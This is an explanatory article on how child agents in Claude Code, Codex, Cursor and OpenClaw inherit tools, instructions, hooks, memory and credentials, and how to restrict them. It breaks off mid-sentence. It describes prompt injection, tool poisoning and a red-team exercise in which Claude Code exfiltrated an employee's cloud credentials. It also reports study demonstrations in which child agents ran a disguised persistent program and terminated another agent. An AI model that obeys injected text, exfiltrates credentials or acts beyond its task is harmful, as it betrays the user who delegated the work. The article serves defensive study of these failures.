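# Source isolation for child agents: controlling what MCP servers, connectors, plugins, skills, memory and hooks can pass on

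## What a child agent is, and what can reach it

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that carries out the model's requests. When the model outputs a request to read a file, fetch a web page or run a command, the program does so and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next request. Coding assistants, research systems that run unattended for hours, and personal assistants with access to someone's email all work this way.

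Many of these programs let a parent agent hand part of its work to a child agent, which the program starts for that task. Most products call the child agent a subagent. Willison (2026), a programmer who publicly logs developments in language models, found that many coding agents supported this pattern by March 2026, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

An agent usually delegates to a child to save space in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Searching a large body of code can fill that window, so the child searches in a window of its own and returns a summary. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, says in its manual page *Subagents* that it designed its ready-made children after studying conversations that had run into the window's limits.

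The program gives a child agent more than a task message so that it can do its work. The program may add tools, standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions and access to accounts. Each of these comes from a source, which is anything outside the model and the task message that can add instructions, tools, code or credentials to an agent at run time. Most users could not list the sources that reach their agents' child agents, and the products' default settings do little to help them.

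### How an agent program builds a context and a tool list

A language model keeps nothing between one call and the next. Each time the program consults it, the program has to send the whole working text again, along with the list of tools the model may ask for. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, set out the steps for an agent runtime of their own. At the start of a turn the program gathers:

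- the user's request and the conversation so far
- the system instructions, which are standing text placed ahead of the conversation
- the schemas of the available tools
- any relevant memory, the state of any plan, and constraints from the application that hosts the agent

The model returns either a final answer or one or more proposed tool calls, each with a tool's name and arguments. The program checks each proposed call against its permission rules and either allows it, asks the user, or denies it. The program runs the allowed calls, cleans up the results, adds them to the context and queries the model again, until the model returns a final answer or the turn reaches its limit.

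Jin and colleagues separate registration from authorization, which users easily confuse. Registration determines whether the model can see a tool and request it, while authorization determines whether a particular call, with its arguments, may go ahead. Hiding a tool shortens the model's list, but their design uses the permission check as the boundary because they assume that natural-language instructions cannot reliably serve as one. They claim no formal safety guarantee for this design.

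### What happens when a parent starts a child

A parent usually starts a child with an ordinary tool call. The parent's model writes a task message and may choose a named type of child. The program builds a second context from the child's own system instructions, the task message and whatever else loads automatically. It then assembles a second tool list and runs the same loop. When the child finishes, the program returns its last message to the parent as the result of the call. Children can often start children of their own. Claude Code allows three layers below the main conversation by default and Cursor two, while Codex allows only one.

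A child agent normally inherits its parent's tools. In Cursor, it receives all of them, including those from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools and data to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Codex works much the same way. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that a file defining a custom child can set its sandbox mode (the limits the operating system places on its commands), its MCP servers and its skills (folders of written instructions that an agent loads when a task seems to call for them). If the file omits any of these, the child inherits them from the parent session.

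Codex also reapplies choices the user made during the session, such as switching approvals off, even if the child's file sets different defaults. The same file can mark a child as read-only. Which setting applies therefore seems to depend on what the user changed interactively before the child started, and the file doesn't show those changes.

A fork is a child agent that starts with a copy of the parent's conversation and tools. The copy includes any hostile text the parent has read.

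### Four kinds of delivery

The sources put different things into an agent, and a control that works for one of those things can be useless for another.

Sources most commonly reach a child agent as text that the model reads. This includes instruction files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the program loads into the context automatically, as well as memory notes, web pages and tool results. The model receives all of it as one stream. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them.

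Databases solved a similar problem by sending a query and its values through separate channels, so a value can never become part of the command. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, point out that skills have no such separation, because the author's instructions and the data a skill consumes are both plain language in the same context. Training reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Anthropic reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts on an outside benchmark, and in 5 to 6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. These are a developer's figures for its own model, and the higher rate is the relevant one when an attacker can keep trying.

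A source can also deliver tool definitions, each with a name, a description and a schema for the arguments. A definition expands what the model can make the program do, and its text enters the model's context before any tool is called. Jin and colleagues list hidden instructions in tool descriptions as a threat, which they call tool poisoning. According to the March 2025 MCP specification, in the copy hosted by Glama (2025), implementers should treat tools as arbitrary code execution and distrust descriptions of a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server.

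Some code runs without the model choosing to run it. The clearest example is a hook, a command the agent program executes at a set event, such as before each tool call. An MCP server on the user's own machine is another, because the program launches it as a process whether or not the model ever uses it. A well-behaved model offers no protection against either, since it doesn't decide whether they run. Scripts inside skills partly fit this description. The model decides to run the script, but as Li and colleagues note, the script's source never enters the context and only the output does.

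The last kind is credentials, meaning the passwords, tokens, keys and logged-in sessions that let a program act as a particular person. Often nobody gives them to the agent, but it can reach them in files, environment variables or the browser of the account it runs under. In February 2026, in a controlled exercise, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. No rule stopped the agent from reading the credentials file or blocked the transfer. Anthropic concluded that only controls of that sort would have worked, because the instruction came from the user. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, keeps credentials in the host computer's keychain and gives the agent's virtual machine a limited session token that can be revoked separately.

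Standard software security practices address only part of this problem. Pinning a dependency, which means fixing it to one reviewed version, protects against changes in its code, but Anthropic's engineers observe that it does not protect against injected text. Their example is a connector, a hosted link between an agent and an outside service, that links to a code host. It can pass every malware check and still bring a poisoned project description directly into the agent's context.

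### The catalogue of sources

Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* calls the features around the model the extension layer. *Steering Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, lists seven ways of instructing the agent and compares them by when they load, how well they persist through a long session and how much authority they carry. For a child agent, it also matters who can change a source after the user has approved it and whether the child receives it automatically. The last column below is based on the documentation that Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor publish for their coding agents. It describes ordinary child agents rather than forks, which copy their parents.

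| Source | What it delivers | When it loads | Who can change it after approval | Does a child usually get it by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP servers | Tool definitions, readable data and prompt templates; a local server also runs code on the user's machine | When the program connects; the tool list can change later | Local: whoever can update the installed program. Remote: the operator, at any time | Yes in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, unless a definition narrows the tools |
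| Connectors | Tool definitions, text from the outside service, and use of the user's account there | When the user links the account; new text arrives with each call | The operator, and anyone who can write to the data behind the link | Usually, where the tools arrive through MCP |
| Plugins | Whatever they bundle: skills, hooks, MCP servers, definitions of child agents | When the user enables them, then for the whole session | The publisher, through an update | Usually, part by part |
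| Skills | Text, sometimes with scripts | Name and description at the start; instructions when the model judges them relevant; other files and scripts on demand | The author, anyone who takes over the author's account, anyone who can write to the folder | Usually within reach; the full text loads on use |
| Instruction files | Text | At the start; those in subfolders when the agent works there | Anyone who can write to the project or the user's settings folder, often including the agent | Yes for most children in Claude Code |
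| Persistent memory | Text | At the start of later sessions | The agent, and so any text that steers it | Differs by product; Claude Code withholds the parent's |
| Hooks | Code | At a set event | Anyone who can edit the settings file or plugin that defines them | Yes in Claude Code |

Plugins have their own row because installing one package adds several kinds of source at once, although the other rows cover each kind separately. *Codex and Subagents* (Srivastav and Gil Guzman, 2026) presents Codex plugins that combine skills, apps and MCP servers. A user who installs such a plugin for the written instructions in its skills may not notice that it also includes a server.

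The fourth column shows where a source can come to differ from what the user approved. Anyone can read a locally installed tool's code and pin its version, but a remote tool can change its behavior at any time after approval. Model Context Protocol (2026) expects tool lists to change, and its 2026 revision gives each server's list a freshness period that sets how long a client can rely on its copy. OpenAI's *Customization* distinguishes a server's tools from its readable data and prompt templates, which means that a server can alter the text an agent reads without changing the tools the user approved. Li and colleagues describe permission for a skill as attached to the skill's identity rather than to the version the user saw, so a later edit keeps the earlier permission.

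Content can also pass from one row to another. A skill that can write files can rewrite an instruction file, which will change the agent's behavior even in sessions where nobody uses the skill. If the agent saves an injected sentence to its memory, it loads that sentence again at the start of each session. If you withhold skills from a child but let it load the project's instruction files, it may still receive instructions that a skill wrote there.

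### Authority that comes with the place

An agent's authority is what it can make happen through its tools, its credentials and the code that runs on its behalf. Someone grants part of it for the task. The rest is ambient authority, which the agent has because of where it runs. The tutorial for the Pony programming language defines ambient authority as the rights implicitly granted to a program so that it can reach the network, the file system or other programs.

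Two Unix commands for copying a file show the difference. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two file names to the program cp, which opens the files itself. It can do that only because it runs with all of the user's file access, so it could also open the user's tax return. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` makes the same copy, but the shell, the program that reads the command line, opens both files and passes them to cat. Cat never needs the right to open a file by name. According to *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, a process cannot get access to such an open file by guessing. It must inherit the file from the process that started it or receive it explicitly from another process.

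The shell in this example also applies attenuation, the rule that a child can receive no more authority than its parent holds, and usually receives less. It opens the first file for reading only, although the user is allowed to change it. On an ordinary system, though, cat still runs under the user's account, so its code could open other files that the user can access. Similarly, a child agent with one carefully chosen tool and an unrestricted command line can use the command line to reach things the tool does not expose.

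Programs have long been given more authority than they need. *The Structure of Authority* (2005) attributes this to a lasting conflict between common practice, which grants too much authority to get programs working, and security principles, which call for the least that will do. A design guide for the Pony programming language describes a component that only looks up host names but holds a token that also lets it open files and start processes, because passing the full token everywhere was the simplest thing to write. Broad authority is more dangerous when a program takes directions from several parties. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its legitimate authority for someone who was never entitled to it, and an agent that obeys a sentence in a downloaded document fits that description.

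In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro propose judging any access control system by how well it lets people share the rights that cooperation needs while limiting the spread of rights that would create vulnerabilities. The same test suits delegation to a child agent. Giving a child no tools limits the spread of rights, but it also makes the child useless because it lacks the rights it needs to cooperate.

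### A fresh context is not isolation

Suppose a developer downloads a project and accepts the trust prompt, which an agent program shows before it acts on configuration found in a folder. She then asks her agent to have a child agent draft release notes. The child receives one sentence of instruction and none of the parent's conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code still loads the project's instruction files into the child's conversation, offers it the parent's MCP tools and runs the session's hooks around its tool calls. The child's context therefore contains a stranger's standing instructions before it looks at any changes, and a stranger's hook runs on the developer's laptop each time the child uses a tool. If she has linked her code host account with permission to publish, the child can publish under her name.

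The products' terminology encourages the mistake. Cursor advertises context isolation, by which it means that bulky intermediate output stays out of the main conversation. Its child agents share the parent's working copy of the project unless the user asks for a Git worktree or a cloud environment. A worktree gives the child its own folder and branch on the same machine, which stops children from overwriting one another's edits but, by itself, leaves the user's logins in place. A cloud environment gives the child its own virtual machine, which is a much stronger boundary, but the child still has whatever MCP servers the team has configured there.

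Starting a child with an empty conversation can increase the risk. If the developer earlier told the parent to leave the payments folder alone, the child still has access to the folder but never saw that instruction. Anthropic advises users to restate in the task any rule the child must follow.

Still, a fresh context gives some protection. Hostile text that the parent read earlier does not reach the child automatically, as it would in a fork. A child can also read untrusted pages for the parent and return only a few facts. However, a fresh context limits only the text that comes from the parent's conversation.

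### A sealed set

A sealed set is the complete list of instructions, tools, code and credentials that a child agent may use. The list is fixed when the child starts and enforced outside the model. A set is sealed if it meets three conditions.

1. Every source is on the list.
2. Nothing on the list exceeds what the parent holds.
3. Nothing joins the list after the start.

Under the first condition, a child does not get anything its definition leaves out. In Codex, however, a child inherits the parent session's value for any field missing from its definition. A short definition can therefore produce a more powerful child than a long one, and a reviewer cannot tell what the child has without also inspecting the parent session.

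The second condition is attenuation, which inheritance usually but not always satisfies. Cursor's cloud children use the MCP servers configured for the team and ignore those of the local session, so a parent can start a child with tools the parent never had. In Claude Code, a child's definition can also declare a server whose tools the parent does not receive. This can be useful, for example to keep long tool descriptions out of the parent's context window. But a parent influenced by injected text could then use a child to do what it could not do alone.

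A list made only of names does not meet the third condition. If an entry names a skill and the skill's folder changes during the run, the set then includes new instructions under the old name. Each entry therefore has to refer to fixed content, ideally by a digest, a short code that is computed from the content and changes when the content does. This works for files but is harder for a remote service. The user can fix which service the child may reach and which operations it may request, but the operator controls what those operations do.

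The definition includes enforcement outside the model because telling the child to use only certain tools doesn't prevent it from using others. According to Anthropic, model-level defences shape what an agent tends to do, while boundaries in its environment determine what it can do. A sealed child will still read web pages and files during its task, and some of them may contain injected instructions. Sealing limits what the child can do if it follows them.

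The practical objection is that nobody knows what to put on the list. Li and colleagues argue that although a runtime may confine a skill, neither the user nor an auditing tool can judge whether the confinement fits, because the format does not require a skill to state what it needs. *The Structure of Authority* suggests an answer by arguing that nobody can know the least authority while security is treated as a separate concern. It becomes known only when a person makes a request through an interface or one part of a program makes a request of another. Delegation is such a request. By the time the parent writes the task message, the task is specific enough to determine which files, tools and accounts it requires.

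## Claude Code: what a subagent receives and what can be withheld

Claude Code users define a child agent in an agent file, which is a text file with named fields at the top and the child's standing instructions below. The file requires only a name and a description, which the parent's model uses to determine whether to delegate a task and to which child. If the user omits the tool, server and permission fields, the child mostly gets what the parent session has.

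These defaults change often. The rules here come from Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* as of 23 November 2026. Eight months earlier, Anthropic told developers using its Agent SDK, a library for building programs around the same agent, that a child could not start other children and received no skills unless its definition listed them. By November, children could start other children and use skills their definitions didn't list. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, counted 203 pages of official documentation on 12 November, with 41 pages added and 29 removed since late August.

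### What loads at startup

An ordinary subagent starts without the files its parent has read or the skills its parent has used. Claude Code adds environment details, such as the working folder, to the subagent's own instructions. It also supplies much else that neither the agent file nor the task message mentions.

| Source | What an ordinary child gets by default | How to withhold it from one child |
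|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | Every level the main conversation loads, from the user's own file to the organisation's | `omitClaudeMd: true`, with exceptions |
| Git status | A snapshot of the branch, its state and recent commits | No field does this |
| Built-in tools | Most of the parent's | `tools` or `disallowedTools` |
| MCP tools | All those in the main conversation | Leave them out of `tools`, or put `mcp__*` in `disallowedTools` |
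| Skills | Use of any project, user or plugin skill | Leave `Skill` out of `tools`, or put it in `disallowedTools` |
| Session hooks | All of them, from settings files, company policy and plugins | No field does this |
| Persistent memory | None | Leave `memory` unset |
| Permission mode | The main conversation's | `permissionMode`, which some parent modes override |
| Names of other agents | A list of the named agents in the session, if the child can message them | Leave `SendMessage` out of `tools` |

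The `omitClaudeMd` field keeps out the user, project and local instruction files. Files that an organisation's administrators manage still load, unless the child's definition also comes from the administrators. Claude Code also still loads a subfolder's instruction file, and rules tied to particular paths, when the child works with files in that subfolder or on those paths. A child sent to read a downloaded library inside a project can therefore pick up the library's own instruction file even when `omitClaudeMd` is set.

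Two of the built-in children, Explore and Plan, skip the instruction files and the Git snapshot. Anthropic gives speed and cost as the reason, so it would be a mistake to treat either as a hardened child. Claude Code can therefore start a child without the snapshot, but users cannot ask for this in an agent file. On a shared project, the snapshot can pass on text written by other people, because it includes recent commit messages.

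Session hooks are harder to keep out of a child agent. The `hooks` field in an agent file adds hooks for that child, but no field removes the session's hooks. To keep a hook from a child, the user has to remove it from the session that starts the child.

In automated runs, the command-line flag `--append-subagent-system-prompt` also adds text to the system prompt of every child agent, including children of children but excluding forks. Someone reviewing only the agent files would not see this text.

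### Tools

A child inherits the main conversation's built-in and MCP tools if its agent file has no `tools` field. Claude Code then removes eight tools from every child that isn't a fork, some only under certain conditions. Several of these are for interacting with the user, such as the tool for asking a question. A child running in the background, which is the default, keeps only about twenty built-in tools. This limit adds little security, because the remaining tools include the command line, file editing and web fetching, and the child keeps every MCP tool. The same agent file can give a child different tools in the foreground and the background, and Claude Code reports an error only if no tool in the `tools` list remains available.

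Users can list a child's permitted tools in `tools` or its forbidden ones in `disallowedTools`. If a tool appears in both, the child doesn't get it. The permitted list is safer for keeping the set of tools fixed, because a child with only `disallowedTools` will also receive tools from any MCP server the user connects later. An entry such as `mcp__github__*` weakens the permitted list because it admits every tool that server offers, including any added after the list was written.

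Anthropic's example of a list of forbidden tools is for a child called `no-writes`, which cannot use the Write and Edit tools. It keeps Bash, which runs shell commands, and every MCP tool, so it can still change files if the permission check allows the command.

Neither field can forbid part of a tool. If a user puts `Bash(git push *)` in `disallowedTools` to block pushes, Claude Code removes Bash altogether, which restricts the child more than intended. A deny rule in the settings can block only the push, but it applies to the main conversation and all its children. Limiting part of a tool for one child alone requires a hook.

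### Forks take everything

None of these fields affect a fork, because a fork has no agent file. It runs with the parent's system prompt, model, message history and exact tool pool, including the tools that Claude Code removes from ordinary children.

The parent's model can start a fork on its own initiative. Anthropic made this the default for interactive terminal sessions in version 2.1.232 and more widely in version 2.1.302. A fork needs no briefing, and its first request reuses the stored processing of the parent's context, so it costs less than a fresh child that needs the same background. But the fork also inherits any hostile text in that context, and copying the context can defeat the purpose of using a child. Soldani describes a fork that is meant to audit a conversation independently but has inherited that conversation.

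An agent file's restrictions apply only to children started from that file. The parent's model may start a fork instead, which has everything the parent has. A user can prevent this by adding `Agent(fork)` to the deny rules in the settings or by turning fork mode off. A deny rule for `Agent(general-purpose)` also makes sense, since this built-in child gets every tool that children can have.

### Settings that look like restrictions

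Several fields in an agent file have names that suggest limits the fields don't impose. A reviewer who doesn't know this will think the child has less authority than it does.

At startup, Claude Code copies the full text of up to 32 skills listed under `skills` in a subagent's file into the child's context. The list doesn't restrict which skills the child can use, because it can still find and use any other project, user or plugin skill through the Skill tool.

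The `mcpServers` field can be misread in the same way. It can give a child servers that its parent lacks, but the controls for withholding a server are in the tool fields. A file that names one server under `mcpServers` and has no `tools` field should be read as adding to the inherited tools. Anthropic's example starts a browser-testing server from the latest published version, so the code that runs may differ between starts. Naming a fixed version would avoid that.

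The `isolation: worktree` setting gives the child its own copy of the repository. Claude Code runs the child's commands inside that copy and refuses a Bash command if it can't verify that the command's Git operations would stay there. This protects the parent's working files but doesn't block any other source. Permissions also carry over. According to Anthropic, if the user answers a prompt for a shell command with "don't ask again", Claude Code normally saves that rule for the whole repository, including its worktrees.

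By default, a worktree starts from the repository's default branch, so a child sent to review unfinished work may not see that work. If agent teams (a feature for running several cooperating agents) are switched on in an interactive session, a child that the parent gives a name can start as a team member in the main working folder, even though its agent file specifies a worktree.

The `permissionMode` field in an agent file sets which actions need the user's approval, but the parent's mode can override it. If the parent is in `acceptEdits` (which accepts file edits without asking), `auto` (in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place) or `bypassPermissions` (which skips the prompts), the child runs in that mode too. For example, setting a child to `plan`, a mode for read-only exploration, does not make it read-only when the user has switched the main conversation to `acceptEdits`.

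If the parent is in `default` mode, where it must ask for permission, or in `dontAsk`, which refuses anything that would need a prompt, the child's own setting usually applies, whether it is looser or stricter. A parent that must ask before every edit can therefore start a child that need not, which breaks the rule of attenuation for approvals. Since version 2.1.267, Anthropic has prevented the worst case: an agent file cannot put a child into `bypassPermissions` unless the main conversation is already in that mode. When a background child asks for permission and the user gives an answer that lasts for the session, Claude Code also applies that answer to the main conversation.

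The `memory` field gives a child a folder for notes that persist between sessions. It also turns on the Read, Write and Edit tools so the child can maintain those notes. A reviewer whose definition file allows only reading and searching can therefore write once someone adds `memory: project`. As Anthropic describes them, these are the ordinary file tools, so only the permission rules and permission mode would stop the child from editing the project.

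Claude Code also puts the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory file, whichever comes first, into the child's standing instructions. Anthropic recommends the project scope, which lets a team share the file through version control. With that scope, anyone who can commit to the project can add text to the child's instructions.

An agent running as the main session with `Agent(worker)` in its `tools` list can start only children of the type `worker`. In a child's definition, Claude Code ignores the part in parentheses, so the child can start children of any type. Anthropic describes tools as coming from the main conversation and advises leaving `Agent` out of the list for a reviewer that should stay read-only. This suggests that a child with few tools can start another child with more tools.

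### How mistakes in an agent file behave

Claude Code ignores unrecognised field names in an agent file without reporting an error, so a typo can give a child more authority than the user intended. If the user writes `disallowedtools` with a lowercase t, the child keeps every tool the field should have removed. If the user misspells `omitClaudeMd`, the child still loads the instruction files. The same would presumably happen with the correct spelling on versions before 2.1.271, which don't support that field.

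Users can find such errors by starting Claude Code with `--debug` and searching the log. From version 2.1.296, the log lists up to five unrecognised fields per file, along with the likely intended names. But users have to suspect a problem before they check the log.

A mistake in the list of permitted tools is easier to notice. If no entry resolves to a usable tool, Claude Code usually refuses to start the child and returns an error naming the entries. Anthropic sorts the causes into three groups:

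- names that match no tool, usually because of a typing error
- real tools that children cannot use
- valid entries that match nothing at the moment, such as the tools of a disconnected server

Since version 2.1.208, Claude Code refuses to start a child only if every entry in its tool list fails to match a tool. Earlier versions started the child with no tools, and it could return an empty or confusing result. If three names are right and one is wrong, the child still starts with three tools. The missing tool may spoil its work but doesn't give it extra authority.

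An empty `tools` list does not trigger the refusal either, and the child starts without tools. This is useful for a child that only has to work on text in its task message. If the field is deleted, the child inherits its parent's tools, so someone who removes an empty list while tidying the file could give the child broad access by accident.

Some errors make Claude Code skip a project's or user's agent file, again without a message in the session, such as a block of fields that doesn't parse or a name without a description. The parent then cannot start that child and may delegate to a less restricted one. If the block in a plugin's agent file doesn't parse, the file still loads, under its filename. Claude Code cannot read any tool restriction in that block, so the child presumably inherits the full set of tools.

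### Servers and hooks in an agent file

An agent file can also define its own MCP servers and hooks. When the file comes with a downloaded project, a stranger wrote the commands those servers and hooks run.

Before loading an MCP server defined in a project's agent file, Claude Code checks whether the user has trusted the folder that the file came from. Versions before 2.1.238 loaded these servers without this check. Trust in a parent folder does not count, and neither does the automatic trust that Claude Code gives some hooks in non-interactive runs. A folder added from outside the trusted repository needs its own approval. Until the user approves it, Claude Code skips its servers and writes the reason to the debug log.

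The check does not cover a server that the agent file only names, because the user has already configured that server. It also does not cover agent files in the user's own settings folder, or definitions passed on the command line or supplied by administrators.

Hooks in a project's agent file need the same trust. Without it, Claude Code skips the hooks and starts the child anyway. This is the right outcome for a hook that carries a stranger's code, but some hooks are there to restrict the child. Anthropic's example is a database reader whose only tool is Bash, with a hook that inspects each command and blocks SQL writes. If the folder isn't trusted, the child runs without that inspection, and only the debug log records this. The ordinary permission check still applies, but it doesn't make the child read-only as the hook did.

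The example has two further weaknesses. On macOS and Linux, a checking script without execute permission fails and blocks nothing. A list of forbidden words is also easy to leave incomplete. Anthropic prints the script twice, and the first version allows two kinds of write statement that the second blocks. A database account with read-only rights would avoid all of these problems.

Claude Code ignores the `hooks`, `mcpServers` and `permissionMode` fields in agent files that come from a plugin. Anthropic says only that this is for security reasons. One plausible reason is that these files load automatically with the plugin, and a publisher should not be able to use them to attach code or loosen approvals. However, the plugin itself can still include hooks and servers, and Anthropic tells plugin authors to put them there. They then apply to the whole session whenever the plugin is enabled,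 whereas a hook in an agent file runs only while that child does. A user can also restore the ignored fields by copying the agent file into a personal or project folder.

Starting a session with `--strict-mcp-config` limits Claude Code to the MCP servers given on the command line. Claude Code skips any others, including those declared in agent files, and shows a warning that names them. The flag doesn't filter servers inside agent definitions passed with `--agents`, since Anthropic treats those as an explicit choice. Administrators' restrictions on servers apply to every child agent, however the user defines it.

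When two definitions have the same name, Claude Code chooses between them by source, not by the trust check. Definitions from administrators take priority, followed by those from the `--agents` flag, the project, the user's own folder and plugins, in that order. If a developer keeps a restricted child called `reviewer` in her own folder and opens a project that defines another `reviewer`, she gets the project's version, with whatever tools it lists.

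Agent files can also change during a session. Claude Code watches their folders, usually detects an edit within seconds, and uses the new definition from the next delegation. It normally prompts before the agent edits Claude Code's own configuration folder, but Anthropic says `bypassPermissions` mode skips that prompt too. A parent in that mode could rewrite a child's definition and then start the child.

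### The documented researcher, tightened

Anthropic illustrates restricted tools with a child called `safe-researcher`, whose agent file permits Read, Grep, Glob and Bash. Read opens files, Grep searches their contents and Glob finds them by name. According to Anthropic, this child cannot edit files, write files or use any MCP tools. The permitted list also keeps out skills and messages to other agents, and the child has no memory. The following still reach it:

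- its own standing instructions, the task message and the details of its environment
- every level of instruction file
- the Git snapshot
- the contents of whatever files it reads and the output of whatever commands it runs
- all the session's hooks
- any program that Bash can start, and through it the network
- any credentials that those programs can read or use

Bash accounts for most of the danger. A child without the Write and Edit tools can still write files through shell commands. In `default` mode, Claude Code checks where such a command sends its output and asks the user when necessary. If the main conversation is in `bypassPermissions` mode, the child is too, and Claude Code does not ask. Withholding MCP tools also restricts the child less than it seems to, because if the developer has logged in to her code host's command-line program, the child can use Bash to act on the same account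 that an MCP server would have used.

Anthropic lists shell commands, including `cat`, `grep` and `find`, that Claude Code treats as read-only and runs without an approval prompt in every permission mode. A deny rule for a secret file covers the file tools and commands that name the file, but not a search through the whole folder that contains it or a script that opens it.

The first change is therefore to remove Bash from the list. The child loses the command line, and with it access to the network and the logged-in programs. It also can't run tests or look through the project's history, so this change suits questions about the current code. If the task needs commands, the user can turn on the sandbox, which makes the operating system limit the files and network addresses that commands can reach. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* described the sandbox in May 2026 as covering Bash commands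 and the processes they start, so it would not contain the child's other tools.

The second change, `omitClaudeMd: true`, removes the general instruction files, but subfolder instruction files and path rules can still load as the child moves through the project. If a removed file held a rule the child needs, the parent has to repeat it in the task message.

A third field, `permissionMode: dontAsk`, makes Claude Code refuse any action that would otherwise require a permission prompt. This should rarely matter when only reading tools are left, but it stops a tired user from approving an unexpected read. The field works if the main conversation is in `default` or `dontAsk` mode, works partly in `plan` mode, and doesn't work in any other mode, so the user has to choose the main conversation's mode as well.

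The agent file now has these fields, with the child's instructions underneath:

```yaml
---
name: file-researcher
description: Answers questions about this project from its files
tools: Read, Grep, Glob
omitClaudeMd: true
permissionMode: dontAsk
---
```

The fields `skills`, `mcpServers`, `hooks` and `memory` are deliberately absent because each would add to what the child receives. The `isolation` field is also deliberately absent because a child that cannot write has little use for its own copy of the project.

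The remaining changes lie outside the agent file. The user can pass the same definition with the `--agents` flag, which takes precedence over the project's files and leaves no agent file on disk to edit. In the settings, she can add deny rules for files that hold secrets and turn on `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` to keep the child from reading the rest of her home folder. The `includeGitInstructions` setting can turn off the Git snapshot, but it does so for the main conversation too. Deny rules for forks and the general-purpose child keep the parent from delegating the same work to a less restricted child, but the parent can still do the work itself.

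According to Anthropic, a mod (an add-on that takes part in Claude Code's permission decisions) can approve a call that a deny rule would block on a personal machine. By default, this is possible only if the machine has no administrator-managed settings and the session does not use a Team or Enterprise login. The user has to install the mod first, so the list of installed mods belongs in any review of the child agent.

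Even with these restrictions, the child still receives its own instructions, the task message, any files the administrators require, subfolder instructions, and the text of everything it reads. An injected sentence in a source file can still mislead it, but it has no tool for sending data out or changing the project. The session's hooks still run before and after each of its tool calls with the user's full account access, and no field in the agent file can change that.

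## OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero: memory and tools passed from parent to child

Claude Code gives an ordinary child none of its parent's conversation and gives a fork all of it. Other agent programs differ in what they pass on. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) studies how far an attack can spread between agents when children copy information from their parents. It assumes the attacker has already injected text into one agent, for example through an email or a group chat the agent reads, but cannot touch the host computer or the agent's configuration.

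The study covers three open-source agent frameworks and focuses on OpenClaw, a personal agent that people talk to through chat services. OpenClaw became one of the most starred projects on GitHub within a few months of its release. Its child agents can be task-oriented or session-based. A task-oriented child receives a prompt, does one piece of work and reports back, while a session-based child holds its own conversation with the user over many turns. The two comparison frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, have only task-oriented children.

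### Three rules for a family of agents

Cai and colleagues describe the agents as a tree. The user's main agent, a₀, is the root, every other agent has exactly one parent, and E is the set of parent-child pairs. Each agent a has a role ρ(a), a memory m(a) containing the text it can draw on, and a set of capabilities κ(a), such as starting or ending other agents. For each role r, τ(r) is the set of tools and other resources the role may use.

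A child b of parent a starts in one of three memory modes:

- `inherit-full`: the child inherits all of the parent's memory
- `inherit-partial`: the child inherits a part that the parent selects, written σ(a, b)
- `agent-agnostic`: the child inherits nothing

The model then sets three invariants, which are conditions that a correct program never breaks.

| Invariant | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
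| Termination scope | Terminate(a, b) ⇒ kill ∈ κ(a) ∧ ((a, b) ∈ E ∨ a = a₀) | An agent may end another only if it has the capability to end agents and is either the other's direct parent or the main agent |
| Memory isolation | m(b) ⊆ m(a) for `inherit-full`; m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b) for `inherit-partial`; m(b) ⊆ ∅ for `agent-agnostic` | A child may use only as much of its parent's memory as its mode allows |
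| Resource access | Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)) | A child may reach only the resources that its role needs |

The memory rule forbids copying more than the chosen mode allows. Full copying can therefore be permitted, and whether a program breaks the rule depends on the mode intended for the child. The rule must apply only to inherited memory, because read literally it would prevent an `agent-agnostic` child from holding even its own task message.

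The resource rule compares a child with its role, while attenuation compares it with its parent. A parent without web access could therefore start a "researcher" whose role allows web access and still satisfy the resource rule. Cai and colleagues close this gap later, in one of their defences.

### The four failures

The researchers installed OpenClaw version 3.13, probably the release of 13 March 2026, in an Ubuntu container. They kept most default settings, switched on command-line access, and set up a Discord server where users and agents could talk. They then demonstrated each failure separately but gave no trial counts or success rates, so how often the failures occur is unknown.

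To test memory inheritance, Cai and colleagues told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained a keyword. They had it start a child to tell jokes about history, changed the contents of the file, and sent the keyword to the child. The child read out the new contents, although nobody had given it the rule. The researchers conclude that inheritance is unrestricted and live. The test doesn't show that it is live, because a child with an old copy of the rule would still see the new contents when it opened the file. OpenClaw's model also decides whether to save something to a file, so the child might have got the rule from a file rather than from the conversation.

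The next failure is that the tested version of OpenClaw barely restricted a child's tools. By default, it withheld only four, all for managing sessions, so the child kept the command line, file operations, web browsing and all installed plugins. The researchers started a child on a task unrelated to running programs, then got it to run a disguised program and set it to start at every login. OpenClaw didn't block any of this or ask the user, and it had no check for whether a tool call fit the child's task. The researchers had enabled the command line themselves, so the result applies to a common configuration, not an untouched installation.

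Stale copies were harder to demonstrate. The main agent checked a shared file and recorded the resource as safe, while a child overwrote the file, and the record was still marked safe afterwards. This is a real but fairly old kind of software fault, in which one process checks something and another changes it before anyone acts on the check. In the more serious case, a user corrects the parent and a running child carries on with the uncorrected text. The model implies this can happen, but Cai and colleagues didn't test it.

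In the last demonstration, one child reported the price of Bitcoin every 30 minutes and another updated the price every 10 seconds for an hour. The researchers told the first child to end the second, and it did, but they don't identify the call it used. According to OpenClaw's documentation as of late May 2026, a child can see and control only the children it started itself. Either OpenClaw added that limit after the tested version or the first child got around it, perhaps through the command line.

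### Other models and other frameworks

The researchers repeated the attacks with models from five more vendors:

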